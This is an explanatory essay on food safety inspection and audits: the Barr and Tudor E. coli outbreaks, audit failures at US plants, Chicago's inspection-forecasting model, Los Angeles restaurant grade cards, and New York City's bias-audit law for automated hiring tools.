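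Section 21 has special rules for shops that neither made nor imported the food. A shop selling food under its own name can use the defence if somebody else caused the problem and the shop had no reason to suspect it. The shop must also have made reasonable checks or reasonably relied on the supplier's checks. A shop selling another company's brand doesn't have to show that anyone checked the food.

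Before 1990, a retailer could often defend itself with a written warranty from its supplier. Under the 1990 Act, a supermarket selling own-brand ham needed to know how the supplier made it. Supermarkets sent inspectors into factories and wrote their own standards, so a factory that supplied several chains could face a separate audit from each. In 1998 their trade association, the British Retail Consortium, published a common standard, and private certification companies began to audit factories against it.

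Hutter and Jones (2006), in *Business Risk Management Practices*, quote the consortium's description of the standard as a "key piece of evidence" for retailers that need to show due diligence. A manager at a large group of catering chains told them that 75% of its food suppliers met the standard. Section 21 wasn't the only reason the standard spread, since a supermarket also loses customers if its ham makes people ill.

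A common standard saves money, but it can reduce the chance that somebody spots a hazard. Suppose a factory supplies six supermarkets and each one's auditor has a 30% chance of noticing a dangerous fault. If the auditors work independently, there is an 88% chance that at least one notices it, compared with 30% if the supermarkets share one audit of the same quality. The drop is smaller if the six auditors would have used similar checklists and missed the same things, or if the shared audit is more thorough.

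It is much harder to find out whether the audits made food safer. The 75% figure counts certificates and does not measure contamination. Researchers would have to compare contamination at similar factories with and without certificates, which is difficult because well-run factories are more likely to seek one.

The best reason to expect a real effect is that a supermarket can stop buying from a dirty factory, which may cost the factory far more than a fine. In *Risk Regulation and Compliance*, a paper for the South Wales inquiry, Hutter and Amodu (2008) conclude from earlier research that large food companies are well placed to make smaller suppliers comply. One catering chain in Hutter and Jones's survey based its directors' pay partly on consultants' audit scores, which gave the directors a reason to improve hygiene but also to prefer lenient consultants.

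Other evidence suggests that more audits don't always give buyers more information. In 2017 an undercover investigation found workers changing the slaughter dates on chickens at a plant owned by 2 Sisters, a large poultry company, according to Just Food's *MPs question UK food inspection processes following 2 Sisters hygiene failings*. Major supermarkets, which had not found the problem through audits, immediately suspended their orders.

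A committee of MPs found that nobody systematically combined the results of the various audits and official assessments of a plant, as Food Manufacture's *2 Sisters food safety incident should act as ‘wake-up call’* (2017) reports. Processors also had 30 minutes' grace before an "unannounced" inspection began, which is plenty of time to stop changing labels but not enough to replace a worn-out machine.

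### Small firms and the inspector's silence

A small food business is less likely than a large one to have a head office, a lawyer or a supermarket's auditor to explain the rules. For *Factors Affecting Food Safety Compliance within Small and Medium-Sized Enterprises*, Yapp and Fairman (2006) interviewed owners and inspected their premises, so they didn't have to rely on the owners' accounts of their compliance. They found that owners often didn't know or understand the rules, didn't trust the rules or the inspectors, or had little motivation to deal with them.

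In related work that Hutter and Amodu cite, the same two researchers found that small firms thought of compliance as "doing all they were told to at an inspection" and cared little about what the law itself required. If a shop has ten faults and the inspector mentions four, an owner who thinks this way will fix those four and believe that the shop complies. A hurried inspection can therefore do harm by reassuring an owner who might otherwise have worried about the other six.

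Hutter and Jones surveyed 204 people at 31 food retailers and caterers in south-east England and Scotland. Managers ranked environmental health officers, the local council staff who inspect food businesses, as the strongest outside influence on how they handled food safety, just ahead of consumers. Two-thirds of all the businesses asked these officers for advice, but only one of the 15 very small caterers did. Such caterers presumably learn about the rules mainly when an officer visits.

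Lawyers came near the bottom of the ranking, and almost 90% of managers at the smallest firms didn't answer the question about them. If small firms had taken precautions mainly to prepare a defence in court, lawyers would probably have mattered more. The survey may have missed the worst businesses, though. No manager mentioned a prosecution or an enforcement notice, and no business reported a bad relationship with its inspectors.

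### Hazard plans and licences for butchers

Food businesses can show due diligence partly through HACCP (hazard analysis and critical control points). *E. coli O157 outbreaks in the United Kingdom* (Pennington, 2014) describes how a business using HACCP lists what could go wrong and identifies the critical steps, such as cooking, where it must prevent this. The business sets safe limits for each step, monitors the step, and decides in advance what to do if a reading falls outside the limits. It also keeps records and checks that the whole system works.

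For cooked ham, the plan might set a minimum cooking temperature and keep raw meat away from the finished ham. A cook following the plan checks the ham with a thermometer and returns it to the oven if it is too cool, but a cook who ignores the plan can still write down a safe temperature without measuring it. One person told Hutter and Jones that consultants were "making a killing out of HACCP" by copying material from the internet and selling it to small firms.

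Pennington, a microbiologist, had recommended HACCP for all food businesses after an outbreak in 1996. Meat from John Barr's butcher's business in central Scotland had led to 503 cases of E. coli O157, a bacterium that can cause bloody diarrhoea and kidney failure. The infection directly killed seventeen people and was associated with four more deaths. Barr's staff cleaned work surfaces with a "biodegradable" liquid, believing the word meant that it killed bacteria. Inspectors hadn't noticed the mistake. Barr pleaded guilty under the Food Safety Act, and the court fined him £2,250.

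While the government negotiated wider HACCP rules, it required butchers who sold both raw meat and unwrapped cooked meat to have a licence. To get one, they had to train their staff, keep raw and cooked meat apart and follow HACCP principles. Licensing began in England and Scotland in 2000 and in Wales in 2001.

There is some evidence that licensing butchers worked. England and Wales had 15 outbreaks of intestinal disease linked to butchers from 1997 to 2000, but only four from 2001 to 2004. Chance alone is unlikely to explain a fall that large, but publicity about the Scottish deaths may also have made butchers more careful. There was no similar group of unlicensed butchers to compare them with.

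### How contaminated meat reached 44 schools

The next large outbreak came from a licensed butcher. William Tudor's business, John Tudor and Son in Bridgend, South Wales, had supplied local schools for almost a decade, according to BBC News. By 2005 it was selling cold sliced meat to the school meals services of four councils. Pennington led the public inquiry into the outbreak, and the details here come from his 2014 account unless another source is named.

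Tudor bought meat from an abattoir run by his cousin. In 1994 official inspectors gave the abattoir hygiene scores of 15, 35 and then 11 out of 100. Any score below 66 was unacceptable, and the 11 was the lowest ever recorded in Great Britain. The government received advice to revoke the abattoir's licence, but the abattoir stayed open. It was supposed to have a HACCP system from 2003 but still didn't have one when the outbreak began.

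E. coli O157 lives harmlessly in cattle and can get onto meat during slaughter. Cooking kills it, but Tudor's staff used the same vacuum-packing machine for raw and cooked meat, so bacteria could pass from the raw meat to the cooked meat. Schools served the meat cold, without cooking it again. Investigators later found closely matching bacteria in the patients, in leftover meat from five schools, in a raw joint at Tudor's premises, and in cattle on a farm that supplied the abattoir.

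Tudor had a HACCP plan, but it was badly wrong. For some products it gave a physically impossible rate of cooling after cooking, and it left out the cooked meats that Tudor bought in and processed, which were a major part of the business. barfblog's *E.coli butcher lied about his hygiene awards* reports that the plan also falsely claimed the factory had completely separate areas for raw and cooked meat. Most of the staff had never seen the plan or didn't know what HACCP was. Staff usually cleaned the machinery with a product made for washing trucks.

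Council officers inspected the business regularly, and some of them came close to discovering these problems.

| Date | What officers saw or did | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| April 2001 | An officer wrote that many records were in the same handwriting and colour of ink, and wondered whether some were "fixed" | Later officers didn't follow up her note |
| 18 January 2005 | Tudor couldn't produce his records and said they had been "taken home for updating" | This was a lie |
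| 2 February 2005 | Officers came back | One person had filled in temperature records from 28 July 2004 to this date in a single ink |
| About August 2005 | The council gave Tudor a new butcher's licence | The HACCP plan still had fundamental flaws |

A forensic scientist concluded that somebody had written records in batches instead of when the readings were supposedly taken. The dates suggest that Tudor forged the records to show to inspectors. Officers had also inspected the business on 28 July 2004, so the single-ink entries cover the 27 weeks between two inspections.

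One officer, who visited five times in 2005, told the inquiry that she had taken at "face value" the manager's explanations about training and about cleaning the packing machine between raw and cooked meat, according to barfblog's *E. coli butcher failed to follow food safety rules*. She knew that there was only one machine but didn't think it posed "an imminent risk". Barfblog's *E.coli butcher* reports that another officer admitted she hadn't checked Tudor's claim that his staff had hygiene certificates. Tudor had admitted that they were never trained. The officer responsible for advising him on his HACCP plan had been in the job for only a few months.

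The licensing scheme had been lenient from the start. An officer thought Tudor should take an intermediate food handling course, but other butchers were having similar problems, so the council set them all an exam instead. The exam had 26 questions and a pass mark of 50%, according to *Officer defends butcher decision*, News Sniffer's copy of a BBC report.

The councils that bought the meat could also have protected the children by refusing to buy from Tudor. The inquiry found their process for awarding the contracts "seriously flawed". The councils could have demanded the kind of evidence that supermarkets demanded from their own-label suppliers.

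Doctors reported the first cases on 16 September 2005, soon after the start of the school year. The outbreak reached 118 confirmed and 39 probable cases, most of them children, and 44 schools had at least one case. Thirty-one people went to hospital, and eight of them had a complication that can destroy the kidneys. Mason Jones, a five-year-old who had just started school, died on 4 October.

Bridgend Council closed the business with an emergency order in September 2005, but it was later allowed to resume trading, according to BBC News. In September 2007 Tudor pleaded guilty to six charges of placing unsafe food on the market and one of failing to protect food from contamination. The court banned him from managing a food business and sentenced him to 12 months in prison, of which he served 12 weeks.

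### The defence, the inspections or the butcher

Pennington held Tudor responsible for the outbreak, as The Independent's *One butcher to blame for fatal E.coli outbreak* reports, but also found that inspectors had missed clues. Tudor's dishonesty made their work harder. He forged records, lied to officers, and told staff to cut the bad parts off rotten joints or put the meat into a mince mixture that hid the smell.

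But dishonesty can't explain everything the officers missed. They could see there was only one packing machine, and they could have compared the HACCP plan with the meat going through the factory. Asking a few workers would have revealed that most had never seen the plan. Inspectors also missed basic hazards at Barr's business, where the owner was ignorant rather than deceitful and the outbreak was much larger than Tudor's.

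The method of inspection therefore better explains why the danger lasted so long. Officers checked whether Tudor had a plan and records, and accepted his manager's account of what staff did. Cal/OSHA inspectors similarly checked written safety programmes, but Tudor's documents were false as well as unused.

The failure at the abattoir was different because inspectors had looked closely and recorded terrible conditions. Better inspection methods would therefore have added little. The regulator knew enough to act years before the outbreak but didn't act effectively.

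There is little evidence that the due diligence defence caused the outbreak. Tudor pleaded guilty, so no court decided whether his files amounted to due diligence. The licensing scheme already required him to keep HACCP records, and the dates suggest that he forged them for inspectors. He would probably have had much the same reason to forge them without section 21.

But the same files might have helped him if he had faced prosecution for a smaller offence. Investigators brought in a handwriting expert after a child had died and more than 150 people had fallen ill. A magistrates' court hearing a case about one bad joint of ham would probably have seen only neat temperature records. A court needs evidence from outside the firm's own files to judge a defence carefully, and prosecutors may not pay to collect it in a minor case.

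These two outbreaks also give a one-sided view of inspections. Nobody holds a public inquiry when an officer stops a butcher from using one packing machine for both raw and cooked meat before anyone falls ill, so we can't tell from these cases how often the same inspection methods worked.

### Two American plants with excellent audit scores

Private auditors in the United States have made similar mistakes. In 2008 an auditor from AIB International rated a Georgia plant owned by the Peanut Corporation of America "superior". The company had hired the auditor and knew when to expect the visit. Within a year, salmonella in its peanut products had caused 714 reported illnesses, and nine people had died. Nestlé had earlier sent its own auditors to two of Peanut Corporation's plants and refused to buy from either plant.

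Nestlé's auditors worked for a buyer that would lose money if the peanuts were contaminated, while AIB's customer was the plant. The Gujarat experiment is much stronger evidence that this difference matters. The peanut company was also dishonest, like Tudor. It sent customers false test certificates and shipped products it knew were contaminated, and in 2015 a court sentenced its former head, Stewart Parnell, to 28 years in prison.

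Jensen Farms, a melon grower in Colorado, is more like Barr. An auditor gave its packing shed 96% in July 2011, shortly before its cantaloupes caused a listeria outbreak that killed 33 people. The farm washed the melons in water without disinfectant and used equipment that was hard to clean. The auditor could see these problems without having to uncover any deception, but the checklist took few points off for them. A firm can get a high total score despite a fatal fault if it does well on dozens of other items.

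In *Audits and Inspections Are Never Enough*, Powell and colleagues (2013) review failures like these and argue that food companies can't hand responsibility for safety to auditors. Their cases help explain how audits fail, but, like the British outbreaks, they don't show how often.

### What changed after the inquiry

Pennington's inquiry reported in March 2009 and made 24 recommendations, 15 of them about HACCP and related issues. It concluded that the existing hygiene rules should have been enough to prevent the outbreak, so most of the recommendations were about applying them. Inspectors should:

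- audit how a business uses its HACCP plan, and keep a copy on file;
- flag concerns for the next officer;
- base their confidence in managers on evidence;
- talk to employees;
- arrive unannounced unless they have a good reason not to.

Each of these addresses a specific failure at Tudor's. For example, a flagged note about the ink might have led the next officer to look at the handwriting.

Five years later, the Food Standards Agency's *Food and Feed Law Enforcement in Wales* (2014) reported that every Welsh council except Gwynedd had shown it had implemented the recommendations overall. The agency relied partly on councils' own procedures and inspection forms, which set out what officers should do. It also visited ten of the 22 councils, interviewing officers and going to food businesses. In four of them, it found cases where officers had delayed action against a business that broke the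 rules or hadn't moved on to stronger measures.

Two years earlier, the consumer body Consumer Focus Wales had concluded that many of the recommendations hadn't been implemented, according to barfblog's *‘I wouldn’t eat there’ Scottish stadium slated by council*. Councils may have made progress in those two years, or the two bodies may have used different standards. The agency was also partly judging its own programme.

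Since 2012, officers have been able to issue a remedial action notice at any food business in Wales to deal with a risk immediately. Welsh councils used these and similar notices at 48 businesses in 2012–13, up from four in 2010–11. Use of the older, slower hygiene improvement notices fell from 648 to 420. The agency points out that more businesses were complying with the rules by then, but the fall could also mean that officers were less willing to use formal notices.

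Progress on shared equipment was slower. The agency published guidance on cross-contamination in 2011. In 2014, nine years after Mason Jones died, it was still waiting for research before completing a revised section on using the same complex equipment for raw and ready-to-eat food.

The inquiry had also recommended independent hygiene audits for companies that supply meat and other high-risk food to public bodies. The agency replied that it had no power to require them, and reviewed public purchasing instead. Given the American cases, such audits would have helped only if the auditors had looked closely and hadn't depended on the supplier for their income.

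The agency reported better results at meat plants that it inspects itself. From October 2009 it wrote monthly to the worst plants and charged some of them for extra inspectors, and from 2012 it published their names. The share of plants it considered broadly compliant rose from 64% to 81.6%, and the share causing concern fell from 9% to 3.2%. However, the agency's own staff made these assessments, and there was no comparison group.

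Illness figures don't settle the question either. Laboratories in England, Wales and Scotland found E. coli O157 in 1,039 people in 1995 and 1,029 in 2012. But even perfect inspections of butchers might barely change the total, because most infections happen outside known outbreaks and many come from farm animals or other people.

The work was still divided in much the same way in 2026. Councils inspect most food businesses, and the national agency audits the councils. *Local Authority Approved Establishment Audit Summary Report (England)* (2024) covers such audits for English plants handling animal products. Bridgend now shares its food inspection service with Cardiff and the Vale of Glamorgan. A larger team could make it easier to pair a new officer with someone who has inspected a meat factory before.

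In a trial with five supermarket chains, the agency also tested a different approach for the largest retailers, using the companies' own hygiene data to judge how well each chain controlled risks across all its shops. This could free council officers to spend more time at small businesses, which depend on them most. But the agency would rely more on figures from the supermarkets and their auditors, and officers would still have to visit some shops unannounced to check those figures.

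## Restaurant inspections: choosing where to go and publishing the score

Restaurants are better than meat factories for studying how inspectors choose and judge sites. A large city has thousands of similar kitchens, and inspectors visit most of them every year. Chicago's health department makes unannounced visits to over 15,000 food businesses, most of them twice a year, far more often than OSHA reaches most workplaces. Each inspector also judges many kitchens, so researchers can compare one inspector's results with another's.

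Harm is much harder to measure, because people who fall ill often can't tell which meal was responsible. The health department of King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, received 3,280 complaints from 2011 to 2016. Laboratory tests traced only 21 of them to a restaurant in the county, as Handan-Nader, Ho and Elias report in *Feasible Policy Evaluation by Design* (2020).

### Chicago's order of visits

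In 2015 Chicago began using a statistical model to decide which restaurants to inspect first. The model estimates the chance that an inspector will cite a restaurant for at least one of 14 critical violations, such as keeping food at an unsafe temperature. It changes only the order of routine visits, so restaurants it rates as low-risk are still inspected, but later.

*Hindsight Analysis of the Chicago Food Inspection Forecasting Model* (Kannan, Shapiro and Bilgic, 2019) was the first independent study of the city's model. Chicago built the model from 17,075 past inspections, using 16 factors that included earlier violations, the time since the last visit, the day's temperature and the number of burglaries nearby. The city then tested it on 1,637 inspections from September and October 2014, in which inspectors had found critical violations at 258 restaurants. Inspectors had reached 141 of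 these restaurants in the first month, and would have reached 178 if they had followed the model's order, according to Route Fifty's *How Chicago Is Catching Restaurant Health Violations Faster* (2015). On average, they would have found critical violations 7.4 days earlier.

Inspectors didn't follow the model's order during those two months. Analysts simulated it by rearranging the visits on paper and assuming that a violation found on one day would have been there on any other. But a fridge that was too warm in October may have worked in September. Kannan and colleagues found that inspectors cited two temperature-related violations more often in warmer months.

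If the model helped inspectors catch problems earlier, they should have found fewer violations when responding to customers' complaints after the city adopted it. Instead, they found more violations on both routine and complaint visits. City staff thought changes they had made to the inspection programme could explain the increase. The data therefore don't show whether the model sped up the discovery of violations in practice.

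### Strict and lenient inspectors

The model's predictions depended most on who had last inspected the restaurant. The city had sorted its inspectors into six groups. The strictest group found critical violations in 40.6% of inspections and the most lenient in 2.4%.

Each factor in the model multiplies the odds of a citation. A critical violation at the last visit multiplies them by 1.5, while a last visit by the strictest group of inspectors multiplies them by 4.7. A restaurant with a clean record whose last inspector came from the strictest group has about eight times the predicted odds of an otherwise similar restaurant that had both a serious and a critical violation but whose last inspector came from the most lenient group.

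In the test, the model placed all 99 restaurants last seen by the strictest group of inspectors among the first 234 visits. Inspectors cited 43 of them (43%), compared with 16% of all restaurants. If the same inspectors tend to return to the same restaurants, the model may have predicted the inspectors' strictness rather than the danger, though Kannan and colleagues couldn't rule out that these restaurants were more dangerous. They recommended dropping the previous inspector as a factor because a restaurant has no control over who inspects it. Dropping it would probably reduce the number of days gained in the simulation, but not necessarily the gain in safety.

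Inspectors' strictness also changes during the day. Ibanez and Toffel's *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment* analysed thousands of inspections and found that inspectors cite more violations after visiting a place with poor or worsening compliance. They also cite 3.2% fewer violations with each further inspection in a day, and 5.1% fewer when a visit may keep them past the end of their shift, according to The Counter's *Oh rats! Food safety inspectors are more lenient toward restaurants*. At 3.2% a visit, the fifth restaurant of the day would get about 12% fewer citations than if it had been inspected first.

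Jin and Lee found that an inspector new to a restaurant reports 13% to 18% more violations than the previous inspector did on a second visit, probably because inspectors pay more attention on their first visit.

### Reminding inspectors what to look for

In *Do Checklists Make a Difference?*, Ho, Sherman and Wyman (2018) found no sign that a checklist made restaurant inspectors more consistent, as supporters of checklists expect. They studied an accidental test in King County, which revised its health code in 2005 and put half of the items on a checklist. Inspectors still had to recall the other half and write them down. Among items whose meaning had stayed the same, the study compared the change in citations for those on the checklist with the change for the rest, using more than 95,000 inspections from 2001 to 2009.

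Results were different in Florida, where inspectors received handheld devices that reminded them of 1,000 possible violations. Jin and Lee, in *Inspection Technology, Detection, and Compliance*, found that inspectors detected 11% more violations after getting the devices, and that using them was associated with fewer outbreaks of illness from restaurants. The devices may also have helped in other ways, such as making violations quicker to record. The King County comparison better isolates the checklist's effect, because anything that affected all items equally cancels out.

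King County later had more success with training. According to the Healthy Food Policy Project, it randomly assigned half its inspectors to visit restaurants in pairs one day a week for four months. The two inspectors scored each kitchen independently and could then see where they disagreed. Handan-Nader and colleagues report that this made inspections more accurate and consistent.

### Predicting citations instead of danger

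A model trained on past citations predicts citations, which depend on the inspector as well as the kitchen. Suppose two districts each have 100 restaurants, 20 of them dangerous. A strict inspector cites 16 of the dangerous ones in the first district, and a lenient inspector cites four in the second. The model will rate the first district as four times as risky. If the agency inspects that district more often, it will find more violations there, which will seem to confirm the forecast.

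Chicago limits this problem by eventually inspecting every restaurant. An agency that visits only a small share of its sites would gather less and less evidence from the second district. Johnson and colleagues' model of workplace injuries, built for OSHA's lists, is less exposed to this problem because employers report injuries whether or not an inspector visits, though not always honestly.

Citations are still some evidence of danger. A British study described in barfblog's *Make it mandatory* found that hygiene scores were associated with contamination in food samples from the same premises. But researchers disagree about whether inspection results predict outbreaks.

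### Customer reviews and forecasting contests

Boston looked for warning signs outside its own records, working with the review website Yelp on a contest to predict restaurants' hygiene violations. *Crowdsourcing City Government* (Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues, 2016) reports that the contest cheaply produced reasonably accurate algorithms. The organisers tested them on inspections that took place after the entries were in, so contestants couldn't have fitted their algorithms to the results.

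Accurate forecasts don't help if inspectors ignore them. In a preliminary paper, *Decision Authority and the Returns to Algorithms* (2022), Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues evaluated a pilot of two algorithms, one simpler than the other, at an inspections department. Both predicted much better than the inspectors, but the inspectors could overrule the recommendations and did so often enough that decisions didn't improve. Overruling them didn't serve the department's other goals either.

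In Gujarat, inspectors' own choices worked far better than random ones, while in this pilot inspectors predicted less well than the algorithms. These results are compatible, because inspectors can do better than chance and still do worse than a statistical model. Gujarat's few extreme polluters were probably also easier to identify than the worst of thousands of ordinary kitchens.

Altenburger and Ho (2019), in *When Algorithms Import Private Bias into Public Enforcement*, showed that targeting inspections with consumer data can disproportionately harm Asian restaurants. If diners are quicker to blame an Asian restaurant for a stomach ache, an algorithm that uses their reviews will send inspectors there more often, even if its kitchen is just as clean. Chicago left complaint inspections out of its training data partly for this reason. Altenburger and Ho also found that a statistical method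 for removing the bias works poorly when the groups of restaurants differ a lot in other ways.

*Consumer Reviews and Regulation* (2024), a study of New York restaurants, found that reviews are informative about the kinds of hygiene that customers experience directly but much less so about other kinds. Restaurants that were more visible on review sites also had fewer of the violations that customers experience directly, which fits Holmstrom and Milgrom's prediction that effort goes where it earns a reward. Reviews are of limited use for finding danger, however, because diners can't see how cold a fridge is, and unsafe food temperature is the most common critical violation in Chicago.

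Researchers are still developing the idea. *Continuous Risk-Based Scheduling for Food Safety Inspection* (2026) combines restaurants' inspection histories with signals from customer reviews, so its method will need to account for both inspectors' strictness and diners' prejudices.

### Grade cards in Los Angeles

An inspection score can also affect a restaurant directly if customers see it. In January 1998, two months after a television station broadcast hidden-camera film of dirty kitchens, Los Angeles County began issuing grade cards for restaurant windows. A score of 90 to 100 earned an A, 80 to 89 a B and 70 to 79 a C. Restaurants that scored below 70 got a card showing the number instead of a letter. At first, some cities in the county didn't require restaurants to display the card.

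Jin and Leslie (2003) found in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* that where restaurants had to display grade cards, hygiene scores rose by 5.3% after allowing for changes in the scoring rules. Before the cards, changes in a restaurant's hygiene score had no effect on its revenue. Afterwards, revenue rose by 5.7% at restaurants with an A and 0.7% at those with a B, and fell by 1% at those with a C. For a restaurant with the average revenue of $260,000, an A was worth about $13,000 a year more than a B.

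Inspectors might have raised scores by becoming more lenient, so Jin and Leslie also studied hospital admissions for food-borne illness. Admissions fell by about 20% relative to the rest of California, and the researchers concluded that kitchens had become cleaner.

The finding became very influential, and nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world have since adopted restaurant grades. For *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) identified debates about grading and found that officials or commentators cited the fall in illness in 61% of them. But when they re-examined the evidence, it didn't support the claim.

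### The outbreak before the cards

Jin and Leslie had to estimate how many people would have gone to hospital if Los Angeles had never introduced the cards. They used the trend in the rest of California, which works only if hospitalizations in the two areas would have followed the same trend without the cards. That assumption failed because Southern California had just had one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history, which Northern California had largely escaped. Contaminated eggs from one large ranch were apparently the main cause. Illness was therefore already falling in Los Angeles as the outbreak faded and egg producers improved their practices.

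Ho and colleagues compared reported salmonella cases in Los Angeles with those in neighbouring Orange County, which had no restaurant grades.

| Salmonella cases per 100,000 people | Los Angeles | Orange County |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 25.2 | 24.8 |
| 1995 | 23.6 | 25.5 |
| 1996 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| 1997 | 20.0 | 20.3 |
| 1998 (grade cards in Los Angeles) | 16.1 | 12.0 |
| 1999 | 11.8 | 11.0 |

Jin and Leslie's hospital data began in 1995, after the outbreak had peaked in Los Angeles. Ho and colleagues applied the original method to the rest of Southern California as if that region had introduced grades in 1998. The method showed a fall in admissions of about a quarter, as it did for Los Angeles using the same data.

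The original model had a second fault. Jin and Leslie used other digestive disorders, such as ulcers, as an extra comparison, because restaurant hygiene shouldn't affect them. The effect of the cards should then be

(change in food-borne admissions in Los Angeles − change elsewhere) − (change in other digestive admissions in Los Angeles − change elsewhere).

With the rest of Southern California as the comparison area, and changes measured on a logarithmic scale, this gives (−0.19 + 0.19) − (0.08 − 0.09), or roughly zero. But the original model used a single trend for both kinds of admission outside Los Angeles, which averaged a fall in one and a rise in the other into a change of −0.05. The calculation became (−0.20 + 0.05) − (0.09 + 0.05), or about −0.3, a spurious fall of about a quarter.

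Correcting this fault still leaves a fall of roughly 14% to 18% if the rest of California remains the comparison. But the fall becomes statistically insignificant once the data include campylobacter, the other leading cause of bacterial food poisoning.

Jin and Leslie (2019) replied that admissions in Los Angeles had fallen relative to central and northern California. They accepted that admissions had not fallen significantly relative to the rest of Southern California, and suggested that the cards might have improved hygiene there too. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, find this implausible. Inspectors needed months to issue cards to more than 20,000 restaurants in Los Angeles, so any benefit should have appeared in that city first and spread slowly, but the original method detects an effect of the same size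 across Southern California in the first quarter of 1998.

The outbreak is a much better explanation. The re-analysis doesn't prove that the cards had no effect on illness, because hospital admissions are too few and erratic to reveal a modest effect. It also doesn't affect the findings on scores and revenue.

### Scores near the cutoff

Letter grades make a single point very valuable near the cutoff between grades. In Los Angeles, an inspector took off two points for a dirty but working toilet. That deduction would lower a restaurant's score from 91 to 89 and its grade from an A to a B, which is worth about $13,000 a year less. The owner has a strong reason to clean the toilet, but also to argue with the inspector, who can avoid the argument by overlooking the violation.

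By the end of 1998, about 70% of Los Angeles restaurants scored above 90. Ho (2012), in *Fudging the nudge*, found grade inflation in San Diego, where 90 is also the cutoff for an A. Auditors in Gujarat similarly placed most of their invented readings just below the pollution limit. Restaurants may cluster just above 90 because inspectors are lenient, or because owners who know the cutoff fix just enough to reach it. Los Angeles also let owners pay $161 for an extra inspection after correcting their faults. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers need someone to check the same kitchens without giving a grade.

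### A randomised trial in King County

King County introduced restaurant ratings in 2017. It based each rating on critical violations over four inspections and adjusted for differences in strictness between inspectors' areas. Political pressure meant that no part of the county could go without ratings, so Handan-Nader and colleagues divided it into four regions with similar histories of illness and randomized the order in which the regions received ratings. A separate team, trained by the federal Food and Drug Administration, observed restaurants for 18 months without grading or reporting on them.

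The ratings had no appreciable effect on illness, hospital admissions or how restaurants handled food. With only four regions, the trial might not have detected a small benefit, but the independent observations make a large improvement in kitchens unlikely. The county's regular inspectors may have become less likely to cite critical violations for the same practices. Anyone relying on their scores could have mistaken that leniency for cleaner kitchens.

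The ratings may also have encouraged more people to report suspected food poisoning. That could help the county investigate outbreaks, although the researchers were unsure whether the increase would last.

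## AI laws in force and proposed: what is inspected and what documents protect against

Under New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021*, an employer that uses certain automated tools to screen applicants or choose whom to promote must have an independent auditor test the tool for bias every year. The employer must also tell applicants that it uses the tool and publish a summary of the results, which the city hopes will make hiring software fairer. The city leaves employers to arrange the testing, whereas a restaurant's grade is based on an inspector's visit to the kitchen.

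The city began enforcing the law in July 2023. The law concerns discrimination rather than accidents, but few other AI laws have been in force long enough for anyone to study compliance. The American state laws on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, mostly took effect in 2026 or will in 2027. Their texts show what authorities can examine and what firms gain from documents, but we have little evidence yet of how firms respond.

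### An audit with no pass mark

The auditor calculates the share of people the tool selects from each sex, race and ethnicity, then divides each group's share by the highest group's share to get its impact ratio. If a tool selects 30% of men and 21% of women, the ratio for women is 0.7. American regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, under a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule.

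Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. An employer whose tool selects men twice as often as women can comply by publishing that fact, although it may be breaking other discrimination laws. The city expected applicants to avoid employers with biased tools, which would give employers a reason to buy fairer ones.

That can work only if applicants can find the audits. In *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students looked for them in autumn 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer, as a determined applicant might. Of 391 employers, 18 had published an audit and 13 had published a notice for applicants. Of the 267 advertising jobs in the city, only 14 had published an audit.

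A longer search, described in *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), took hundreds of hours and found more audits, but only 116 by November 2024. About 2% of Fortune 500 companies (the largest in the United States by revenue) had one, although an industry report found that more than 98% of Fortune 500 companies use software to track applicants.

### Why a missing audit proves nothing

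These figures don't measure how many employers evade the law, because it doesn't cover all hiring software. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Of two employers using identical software, one may need an audit while the other doesn't because it gives slightly more weight to a recruiter's opinion. Outsiders can't check how much weight either employer actually gives the software.

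An employer without a published audit may therefore use no such tool, or may have decided that the law doesn't cover its tool. It may also be hiding an audit, or have one that the students failed to find. Wright and colleagues call this null compliance, meaning that researchers can count the employers that comply but can't tell how many of the others are breaking the law. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

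Employers also have a good reason not to publish a bad result. The maximum fine is $1,500 per violation per day, so a violation that lasted all year would cost at most $547,500. A published audit with a ratio of 0.6 could help rejected applicants or a federal agency win a discrimination case that costs the employer far more. As in Arlen's model of corporate crime, looking for a problem creates evidence against the firm, and here the law also requires the firm to publish that evidence.

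The published results fit this explanation. Only nine of the 386 ratios Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8, yet auditors interviewed for a related study believed that many tools on the market, and perhaps most, fall below that level. Several auditors had clients that paid for an audit and then didn't publish it. One employer published an audit with two low ratios and later removed it. But employers with fair tools may also be the most willing to order an audit, so the figures can't prove that employers without published audits are hiding bad results.

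A published ratio above 0.8 isn't strong evidence of fairness either. Gerchick and colleagues found that many audits lacked data on applicants' sex or race, and that tools that seemed to pass the four-fifths rule might fail it if the applicants with missing data were included. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.84. If it also selected 8 of 40 applicants who didn't state their sex, and all 40 were women, the true ratio is 0.71.

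The law did change at least one employer's practice. The employer told the researchers that it uses such tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York City. It is unclear whether this helped applicants, because recruiters can be biased too and the law doesn't require anyone to audit them.

### How the city looked for violations

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces Local Law 144, mostly by waiting for complaints. In June 2025 its commissioner told city councillors that the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination, had received no new resources for the law when it passed, and had received few complaints about it (Mayuga 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*).

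A complaint system suits this law badly. A factory worker can see that a machine has no guard, but an applicant who gets a rejection email usually can't tell whether software made the decision, let alone whether the law required an audit. Complaining was also difficult. DLA Piper reports that 75% of the test calls the New York State Comptroller's auditors made to the city's hotline never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that an operator told one caller to complain to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law.

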